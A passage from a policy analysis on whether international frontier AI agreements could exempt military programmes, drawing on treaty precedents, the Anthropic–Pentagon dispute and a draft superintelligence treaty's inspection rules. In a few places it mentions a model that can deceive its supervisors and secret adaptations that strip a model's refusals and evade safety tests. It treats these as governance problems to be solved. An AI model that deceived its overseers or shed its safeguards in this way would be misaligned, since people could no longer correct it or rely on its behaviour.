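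The convention's managed access lets a host cover a computer, but the American law goes much further and lets the president keep the inspectors out. This provision is also close to a self-judging clause, because the president determines whether there is a threat, and a possible threat is enough. The only stated limit is that a refusal must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons. The preceding section makes it unlawful for anyone else to wilfully obstruct an authorised inspection.

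Under a separate section, if an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant before inspecting, which requires a judge to find probable cause. This requirement is easier to reconcile with the convention because paragraph 41 lets a host take account of its constitutional rules on searches.

If a president refused an inspection outright, the United States would probably violate the convention, because under general international law a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty. Other parties could complain to the OPCW's Executive Council, but they could not send inspectors in by force, and an American court would probably apply the statute. No president is publicly known to have used the power, but it may still have discouraged other governments from requesting inspections they expected to be refused.

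Congress wrote this exemption after the negotiations had ended, so other parties could not bargain over it or demand the same right in return. Anyone assessing whether a frontier AI agreement covers military programmes would need to read its implementing laws as well as its text.

### Trade and the review of security claims

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is much broader than the clauses on ships or submarines, because it covers trade in civilian goods. Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold any information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

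In paragraph (b), a list of three circumstances follows the self-judging words "which it considers necessary". The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to the arms trade and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Lawyers disagreed for decades over whether the state also decides if one of these circumstances exists. American drafters had said in 1947 that they wanted room for real security measures, but not so much that countries could disguise commercial protection as security.

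In *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled for the first time on whether it could review a country's national security claim. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia. It argued that the panel could not review its security claim, and the United States, a third party in the case, agreed.

In April 2019 the panel rejected that argument. It held that the panel must decide, as a matter of fact, whether an emergency exists. An emergency could be an armed conflict or a serious crisis between states, but ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough. If there is an emergency, the state largely decides for itself which interests are essential and what it must do to protect them, subject to lenient tests of good faith and plausibility. Relations between Russia and Ukraine had become an emergency by 2014, so Russia won.

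The United States lost on the same clause in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each challenged the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that President Trump imposed in 2018. The United States argued that excess steel production worldwide was harming its own industry and thereby its security. The four panels held that this was not an emergency in international relations, which had to be comparable to war in gravity.

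The Biden administration rejected the rulings, saying that WTO panels have no authority to second-guess a country's security decisions and that it would not remove the tariffs in response to the rulings. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since the end of 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The appeals therefore left the rulings without legal force, and in 2025 Trump raised the tariffs.

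These cases give some support to both sides of the argument over self-judging clauses. Drafters can limit such a clause by listing circumstances that a tribunal can check, and tribunals have been willing to check them. But the ruling on the steel tariffs took nearly five years, and a powerful state then ignored it.

### Does the exemption follow purpose or precedent?

Treaties may differ in how they treat the armed forces because of their purpose, with governments exempting the armed forces only when a treaty can achieve most of its purpose without covering them. Negotiators may also simply follow precedent and repeat whatever clause they find in earlier texts. The table compares the treaties on both points.

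| Treaty | Position of the armed forces | Could it work without covering them? | Earlier text to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL and the Law of the Sea Convention | Exempt from pollution rules, with a weak duty | Mostly, because merchant ships greatly outnumber warships | 1954 oil treaty, which exempted naval ships |
| Kyoto Protocol | Exempt for certain multilateral operations | Mostly | No close model |
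| NPT safeguards | Explosives banned for most members, other uses allowed | Only in part, because some submarine fuel could be used in bombs | IAEA Statute, which opposed "any military purpose" |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Covered | No | 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no military exemption |
| GATT | State may set trade rules aside for security | Mostly, if states do so rarely | Security exceptions in trade treaties of the 1920s |

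A treaty's purpose explains its treatment of military activity fairly well in all five rows. Precedent explains the maritime treaties, the GATT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not nuclear safeguards, where negotiators had a text that opposed every military use and chose a narrower rule. That rule matched the aim of the treaty they were writing it for, which was to stop the spread of bombs. Precedent also seems to influence negotiators mainly within their own field. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention knew the GATT's security exception, and some of the same governments had exempted their warships under MARPOL, but they did not adopt either clause.

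The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has no general military exemption. It restricts the production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals, whoever uses them. Armed forces depended on some of these chemicals to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and they kept using recycled stocks while they looked for substitutes. Because the protocol controls supply, its drafters did not need to decide what armies could do. This suggests that how a treaty treats military activity depends on whether it regulates supply or use, as well as on its purpose.

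The evidence for any pattern is thin. There are only six cases, including the Montreal Protocol, and the two maritime treaties count as one because their clauses are nearly identical. All are well-known treaties that governments concluded, so talks that collapsed over military access are missing. The reasoning may also be circular, because a treaty's purpose depends partly on what its negotiators could agree on. For example, governments may have aimed the NPT at explosives because some of them wanted to keep the option of nuclear submarines.

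Military demand could explain several of the cases equally well. By the early 1990s the United States and Russia had decided that they could do without chemical weapons, so they gave up relatively little by letting inspectors in. Navies intended to keep their warships, and several states still wanted naval reactors. Armed forces today badly want frontier AI models, which makes the Chemical Weapons Convention a less encouraging precedent than it appears from its text. Nuclear safeguards may be a closer comparison, because governments gave up one military use of the technology, kept others, and are still negotiating how inspectors can distinguish between them.

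## Whether an exemption can separate military from commercial frontier AI

An exemption for military AI works only if people can tell which AI is military. Nuclear inspectors have a somewhat easier task, because uranium in a submarine cannot also be in a power station. A general-purpose AI model is a file of numbers that its developer can copy at almost no cost, so a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency can all use the same model at once.

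### One training run, several products

Developers usually build such a model in stages. They first train a base model on a huge collection of text, code and images, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. The base model has broad abilities but is not yet a product. The developer then trains copies of it further. One copy might become a public chatbot that refuses to help with hacking, and another a government version that refuses fewer requests. An intelligence agency could also train a copy on secret reports inside its own building, and the developer would never see the result.

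When the first stage begins, the developer often cannot say which of these products will follow. If a regulator asked what the training run was for, the developer could truthfully answer that it was building a model to sell to any paying customer. The later versions have clearer purposes, but they get most of their abilities from this first stage.

The AI company Anthropic sells separate commercial and national security versions of its Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares the commercial version with Claude Gov, which Anthropic has supplied to national security users since March 2025. The commercial version's safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Claude Gov users may also do things that the commercial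 terms restrict, including offensive cyber operations.

The two versions only partly match the division between military and civilian customers, however. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the American government, including Congress and the courts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, had trouble that year because the commercial version it was using refused some of its prompts. According to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency and the space agency NASA both began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in April 2026.

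Some military AI is easy to separate from commercial AI. A program that recognises tanks in radar images has almost no civilian market and takes little computation to train, so a frontier AI agreement could exempt it without becoming much weaker. The large general-purpose models that such an agreement would exist to cover are harder to separate.

### American policy on commercial models

The American government wants its security agencies to use much the same models as everyone else. The White House told them in NSPM-11 to prefer commercial and open-source models, and gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly obtain the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim was "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce, which implies that the public often had the better models.

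If this policy succeeds, the most capable model in an American intelligence agency will usually be closely related to one sold to the public. To exempt the agency's model completely, negotiators would also have to exempt the commercial training run.

American military AI could become easier to separate from commercial AI if government agencies trained their own large models. An exemption would then exclude more AI from an agreement. The memorandum also orders a plan for secure government computing facilities that can support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", but it does not specify whether agencies would train large models there or only run them.

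NSPM-11 bars vendors from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval, presumably so that software doesn't stop working in the middle of a mission. Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The rule on changes could weaken a frontier AI agreement. Suppose an agreement requires developers to fix or withdraw any model that can deceive the people who supervise it, and a developer finds that a model it has released can do this. The developer could withdraw the public version on its own, but it would need the government's approval to fix or withdraw the military copy. Unless the agreement bound the government directly, the military copy would in practice be exempt, even if the agreement's text contained no exemption.

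### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

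In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

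On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

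The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one on the Pentagon's national security systems and the other, from 2018, on supply chains in federal purchasing. A day later his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

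Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the wider ban later that month. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges were reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May officials defended the designation while working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's newest technology, to counter cyber threats.

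On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law on national security systems defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. Government lawyers then argued that the company might supply a sabotaged replacement. Lin found no evidence for this either and concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Days later, a Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

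On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under that law or the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation. The two rulings conflict partly because they concern different laws, but the judges also differed over how far to trust the government's assessment of a security risk.

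Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the September ruling stands.

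The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while Lin's ruling protects the company's other business. After the courts' first rulings, the trade publication MeriTalk described a similar division, in which defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. An aerospace engineer might be allowed to use Claude on an airliner but not on a fighter jet, and hardly anyone outside the engineer's company could check whether they complied.

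### Who limits the exempt uses

Both of Anthropic's limits concerned uses that American civilian AI rules exempt. As a supplier, Anthropic could only ask the Pentagon to respect the limits. A government can also avoid such limits by switching to a supplier willing to work without them, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Lin's ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose its vendors.

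The government's case for refusing such limits is stronger than its case for the designations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. A commander could hardly plan an operation on that basis, and a company's executives do not answer to voters. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

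But if suppliers may not set limits, "all lawful uses" leaves legislators and the government itself to set them. The two courts decided only whether the government could penalise a company for refusing to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, not whether the military should use AI for those purposes. Other governments therefore have little reason to treat a supplier's terms as a safeguard on American military AI, and would need commitments from the US government.

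### Four ways to define the exemption

Suppose an agreement requires states to report every training run that uses more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Negotiators want to exempt military work and could define it by purpose, by organisation, by facility or by stage. Five imaginary runs show the difference:

- **Public model:** a company uses 5 × 10^26 operations in its own data centre to train a model for any customer, including the armed forces.
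- **Contract model:** a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations in its own data centre to train a model solely for a defence ministry.
- **Laboratory model:** a defence laboratory uses 2 × 10^26 operations in a military data centre to train a model for itself.
- **Guarded model:** a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a commercial product, but rents a military data centre because it is better protected against theft.
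- **Secret adaptation:** an intelligence agency uses 10^24 operations in its own building to train a copy of the public model on classified reports.

| Run | Exempt if exclusively military in purpose | Exempt if a defence or intelligence body trains it | Exempt if in a military facility | Only military use exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
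| Contract model | Exempt | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Laboratory model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Reportable |
| Guarded model | Reportable | Reportable | Exempt | Reportable |
| Secret adaptation | Too small | Too small | Too small | Too small |

The scope of an exemption by purpose depends heavily on its wording. The table is based on the AI Act's word "exclusively". If negotiators instead used the phrase "related to" from the Council of Europe's convention, the company, like almost every frontier developer, could argue that its public model was exempt too because it meant to sell the model to the armed forces.

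A model's purpose can also change after training. The AI Act applies its rules to a military system once someone uses it for civilian work. A similar rule would take effect too late for a duty to report training runs before they start, because by the time a ministry releases its model to companies, other states have lost their chance to ask questions about the run. An inspector also couldn't confirm a run's stated purpose from the hardware.

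An exemption by organisation is easier to check, because each state can list its defence and intelligence bodies. But a government could exempt a company's training run by moving the company's engineers into a defence laboratory until the run ended. The exemption would also favour states that build their own military models, which could keep them all secret, while a state that buys from companies, as the United States mostly does, would have to report the training runs behind its models. The United States would probably ask for contractors to be exempt as well, as both European instruments allow, and models built under contract would then go unreported.

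Facilities are the easiest of the four to identify from outside, since a large data centre is hard to hide and uses a lot of electricity. But anyone the government admits to an exempt site can train anything there, as the guarded model shows. Negotiators could reduce this problem by limiting the computing power at exempt sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days, but 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years.

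The limit would have to apply to all of a country's exempt sites together, because several sites could share one training run. It would also have to be set in computing power rather than number of chips, because chips get faster every year. Armed forces might still reject it, since they need many chips just to run their models.

An exemption limited to one stage could cover either use or training. If it covered only use, states would still have to report all four large training runs, but if it covered training, they would have nothing to report. The Council of Europe's convention comes close to exempting training because it mostly leaves out research and development.

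### Exempting use but covering training

An agreement could therefore regulate how states train large models while leaving each state free to decide how its armed forces use them. This would protect many of the secrets that matter most to a government, such as its targets and sources. Other states would learn when a defence laboratory had trained a large model and how much computation it had used, but not what the laboratory did with the model.

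Anthropic's supply of Claude to the Pentagon suggests that the stages before and after delivery can be kept separate. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. A better version requires a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. An agreement could therefore apply until delivery without revealing anything about the operations that follow.

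The first serious problem is the secret adaptation, which needs only 1% of the computation that triggers reporting but could remove a model's refusals or teach it much about weapons. Safety tests of the public model would then be poor evidence of how the version in use behaves. Negotiators could also count the computation used to train the original model, which would bring the adaptation's total to 5.01 × 10^26 operations and make it reportable. But this would make every small adjustment to a large model reportable, including thousands by ordinary companies. A sensible rule would probably cover only adaptations that add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard, and other states would find those hard to detect.

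Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. In one common method, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the successful ones. Much of the computation goes into running the model, which looks like ordinary use from the outside. A defence ministry could claim that its data centre was only analysing intelligence when it was also producing training material for the next model. Inspectors could detect this only if they had some access to computing that the ministry considered exempt.

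Exempting military use would weaken an agreement only slightly if states mainly fear that somebody will train a model too capable to control, because rules on training would address most of that problem. If they fear that an army will let AI choose targets without supervision, the exemption would remove nearly all of the agreement's value. It would partly weaken duties to report accidents or withdraw a faulty model, because a fault may appear only after the armed forces have started using the model, and they would not have to tell anyone.

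Exempting only use is still the best of the four definitions for reporting and limiting large training runs. It is also the only one that would require a defence laboratory to report its own large runs, so governments that train military models would resist it most. The United States would give up relatively little while its agencies rely on commercial models, but it would object more if those agencies began training their own in the planned secure facilities.

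## What frontier AI commitments and draft treaties say about military programmes

Governments and companies have made several commitments on frontier AI since 2023, and researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further. These texts are the most direct evidence of how a future frontier AI agreement might treat military programmes, because they resemble such an agreement more closely than rules on warships or tariffs do.

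Few frontier AI commitments and draft treaties mention armed forces, and the effect of that omission depends on who the parties are. A binding treaty between states normally covers their armed forces even if it doesn't mention them, because they are part of the state. A pledge signed only by companies does not cover a defence ministry's own laboratory, even if no clause excludes it, because the ministry is not a party to the pledge.

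| Text | Who makes the commitment | Military programmes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Not mentioned | Political declaration |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Not mentioned | Voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | No clause reported | Voluntary |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No clause reported | Voluntary |
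| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | Military use is its subject | One American official's account |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Undecided | British proposal |
| UN framework | UN members, if they agree | Undecided | Secretary-General's proposal |
| Draft superintelligence treaty, 2025 | Every state that joins | Covered, with lighter inspection | Researchers' draft |
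| Advanced chips treaty, 2025 | States that want to import chips | Depends on certification rules | Researcher's proposal |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and says that "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. A defence laboratory that trains a frontier model is such an actor in the ordinary sense of the words.

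Read literally, the declaration makes everyone responsible for safety but asks for more transparency only "by private actors". No government needed to ask for a military exemption, because the declaration imposes no duty that its armed forces could breach.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. If they could not keep a model's risks below those limits, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies made no exception for military customers, so their promise would cover a model they built for a defence ministry, though not one the ministry trained itself.

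According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed to define "red lines", levels of risk that would require an international response, at the 2025 Paris summit, but they didn't. The United States and Britain also refused to sign the summit's declaration. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that over-regulation could hold the industry back.

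A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, complained instead that the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Britain thus wanted the declaration to address AI's threat to national security, which is compatible with wanting no limits on its own armed forces. France, the host, issued a separate declaration on human control over AI-enabled weapons, which kept the subject out of the main text.

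By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the emphasis had moved further towards companies. According to MeriTalk, the declaration supported "industry-led voluntary measures", which matched positions the Trump administration had taken.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over frontier models:

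- The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Trump also signed the accord, but its duties fall on the companies, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

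Mascellino reports no exemption for military work in the accord. If one of the six companies trained a frontier model solely for the Pentagon, it would therefore have promised to monitor that training like any other. The promise becomes harder to keep once the Pentagon has the model. Anthropic cannot see how security agencies use the government version of Claude, and NSPM-11 bars suppliers from altering a delivered system without permission. An outside auditor would also need a security clearance, which only the government can grant, to examine a classified deployment, so the government could limit an audit even without an exemption.

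The accord's rule on hacking is also compatible with military use. Companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". That wording does not rule out an American cyber unit intentionally using a model to break into a foreign network.

Mahmood criticises the accord for leaving out autonomous weapons and AI-powered drones, and nothing in Mascellino's summary contradicts this. Mahmood also criticises it for not regulating rogue AI agents that could launch sophisticated cyberattacks. This second criticism is less fair, because the accord's rule on unintended hacking is aimed at much the same danger.

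Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The drafters could decide whether a company must apply the same controls to models for security agencies.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Unlike the accord, it includes promises by governments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

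That account includes no clause on defence. A signatory could in principle have to alert the others if a military model caused a serious incident. France could also decide that outside testing of such a model was not appropriate, and the other signatories would have no grounds to object. Vague wording like this gives a government most of the freedom an exemption would, without the need to ask for one. The United States and China did not sign, so the Call would not affect the two largest military programmes even if its wording were strict.

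### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November directly concerns military AI. Its terms are known from an interview Treasury Secretary Bessent gave to CNBC after returning to Washington.

Lawder and Chiacu quote Bessent as saying that, under the agreement, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

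These commitments are quite different. If a general approves an air campaign and software then chooses thousands of targets over the following week without anyone reviewing them, the campaign complies with the rule on launching major operations, because a person launched it, but breaks the rule on "any military decisions". Whether it breaks the rule on "major military actions" depends on whether the campaign counts as one action or thousands.

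Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards", but Lawder and Chiacu's report does not identify any or mention a way for either country to check what the other does. Even a well-drafted rule of this kind would be hard to verify, because an outside observer would struggle to tell a person who approves every target in two seconds from one who studies each target.

Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024. Both the American and Chinese accounts of their meeting record that they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding would extend the principle to conventional forces, but the evidence for it is weaker. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

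Neither understanding limits what the two countries may build. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Even so, the understanding is evidence against the strongest form of the prediction that leading states will keep military AI out of every agreement. The two countries were willing to discuss it, at least when the promise required little of them and nobody would inspect.

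### The British and United Nations plans

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

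The word "always" would include armed forces if negotiators took it literally. Burnham's reason for the compact also applies to them. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, which could happen in a defence laboratory as easily as in a company.

The choice of the G20 as the forum, however, could help a member that wanted to leave out its military. At their 2023 summit in New Delhi, the G20's leaders recorded that the group is "not the platform to resolve geopolitical and security issues", and the member could cite that sentence. But the United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so Britain would at least be negotiating with the states whose military programmes matter most.

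A week before Burnham's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight to support it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that he had made a more general appeal in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.

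The Global Dialogue's mandate would confine governments to the "non-military domain" if they used it to draft the framework. Guterres treated weapons separately in 2023, when he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that work without human control. They have not done so. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the framework and whether it should cover military programmes.

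### A draft treaty that covers armed forces

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has no military exemption. Besides the treaty's general ban on superintelligence, Article IV sets thresholds for training runs. Each party agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and not to permit them within its jurisdiction. The limits would therefore apply to the state itself, including its defence laboratories.

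The limits are far below the computing used to train today's frontier models. States would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. Smaller runs would need prior approval only if they used more than 10^22.

In the imaginary examples used earlier to compare definitions of an exemption, a defence laboratory trained its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is 200 times the threshold for this draft's ban. An intelligence agency secretly adapted a commercial model with 10^24 operations. The agency escaped all four versions of the reporting duty, but it would exceed this draft's limit on further training by a factor of ten.

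Even a much smaller adaptation could be difficult for the agency. Before a run of 5 × 10^22 operations, it would have to report its code and data to the treaty's technical body, whose staff could examine all the data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft requires protection for sensitive data, and its commentary mentions classified data, but the technical body could refuse the run if the agency disclosed too little. Few intelligence services would accept those terms for a model trained on their own secret reports, so they would probably stay below 10^22 operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete in about a week.

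The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or its training cheaper. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft does not exempt military research agencies, so a Pentagon scientist might have to answer a Chinese official's questions, with an American official present.

The draft's limits apply to training and research, so armed forces could keep using existing models to plan operations or choose targets. The draft therefore comes close to the option of covering training and exempting use, although it does this by leaving military use unregulated.

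The technical body can authorise larger runs for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The list of examples is open-ended, so a government could ask the body to add a defence project. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so a generous military exception for only one of them is unlikely.

The treaty does allow for national security in its withdrawal rules. A party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording follows older arms control treaties and leaves the decision to the withdrawing state. But a state could not use it to exempt its army while staying in the treaty. To withdraw, it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention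 requires only 90 days' notice and no such surrender.

The harshest provision is Article XII, which allows cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes to stop a project that is heading for superintelligence. Parties should normally use these measures only as a last resort, but the article does not protect military sites from them. Parties also agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, though a nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that promise after a rival has bombed one of its bases.

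### Inspecting classified data centres

The institute's draft would enforce its limits on training by requiring states to place every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so states would have to declare nearly every military data centre that runs large models. Each state would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations and types, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

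The technical body would monitor declared sites continuously, but Article VII allows it to vary its methods according to a site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security". At sensitive sites, it could use more automated monitoring and allow "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". This is a form of managed access, which chemical weapons inspectors also use, but here the monitoring would be continuous.

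Suppose an air force uses a data centre with 20,000 H100s to run an existing model on intercepted messages. Sealed cameras could confirm that nobody moves the chips, and meters could record the site's power use and network traffic, so foreign inspectors might never enter the main hall. The technical body could also require slow connections between the chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so the air force could keep analysing messages but could not easily train a large model. The inspectors would learn how many chips the air force had there and roughly how heavily it used them, but not what the messages contained.

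If the technical body decides that such methods do not give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. A state that wants secrecy under the draft therefore risks losing the use of its chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, does not require a host that limits access to close the site.

Armed forces would have good reasons to object. A jump in a data centre's power use might reveal that a military operation was about to begin. Equipment that a rival had helped to design could contain a hidden listening device. The draft also lists remote deactivation among the possible methods, and no general would want chips that a hacker might switch off in wartime. (The treaty's Executive Council would control the switch, and the United States and China, its first members, would both have to agree to use it.)

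Another objection is that the monitoring might not work. The draft's own commentary says the security features of current chips are probably too weak to stop a determined owner from bypassing remote monitoring, and cites an estimate that better ones would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access, which the provision for sensitive sites is meant to reduce. The commentary also says that treating some sites differently might make the treaty look unfair.

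Inspections on request could not replace continuous monitoring, because a run could finish before inspectors arrived. By the draft's figures, 20,000 H100s could reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in about 14 hours, and a state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Executive Council ordered a visit. Inspectors would have a much better chance of catching a run the size of the largest hypothetical example, 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the same chips more than nine months.

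The draft's largest concession to military secrecy, though not labelled as one, is that every challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore block a visit to its own secret laboratory, while France or India would have no veto and could face up to 20 inspections a year. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it.

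A secret programme could still be discovered despite a veto. The draft relies on national intelligence services as well as inspectors, and it suggests tracing chips through several years of sales records. The commentary argues that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. This argument is weaker for China, where smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s.

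The draft also protects whistleblowers, including public officials, from dismissal and prosecution, and requires states to offer them asylum. An American intelligence officer who told the technical body about a secret training run would normally risk a long prison sentence. The draft would oblige the United States to protect that officer, and governments might resist this obligation even more strongly than inspections.

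### Proposals that leave the question open

Other proposals are less specific about who must comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an international agency that would certify each country's frontier AI rules, and a treaty that would stop countries without certification from importing advanced chips.

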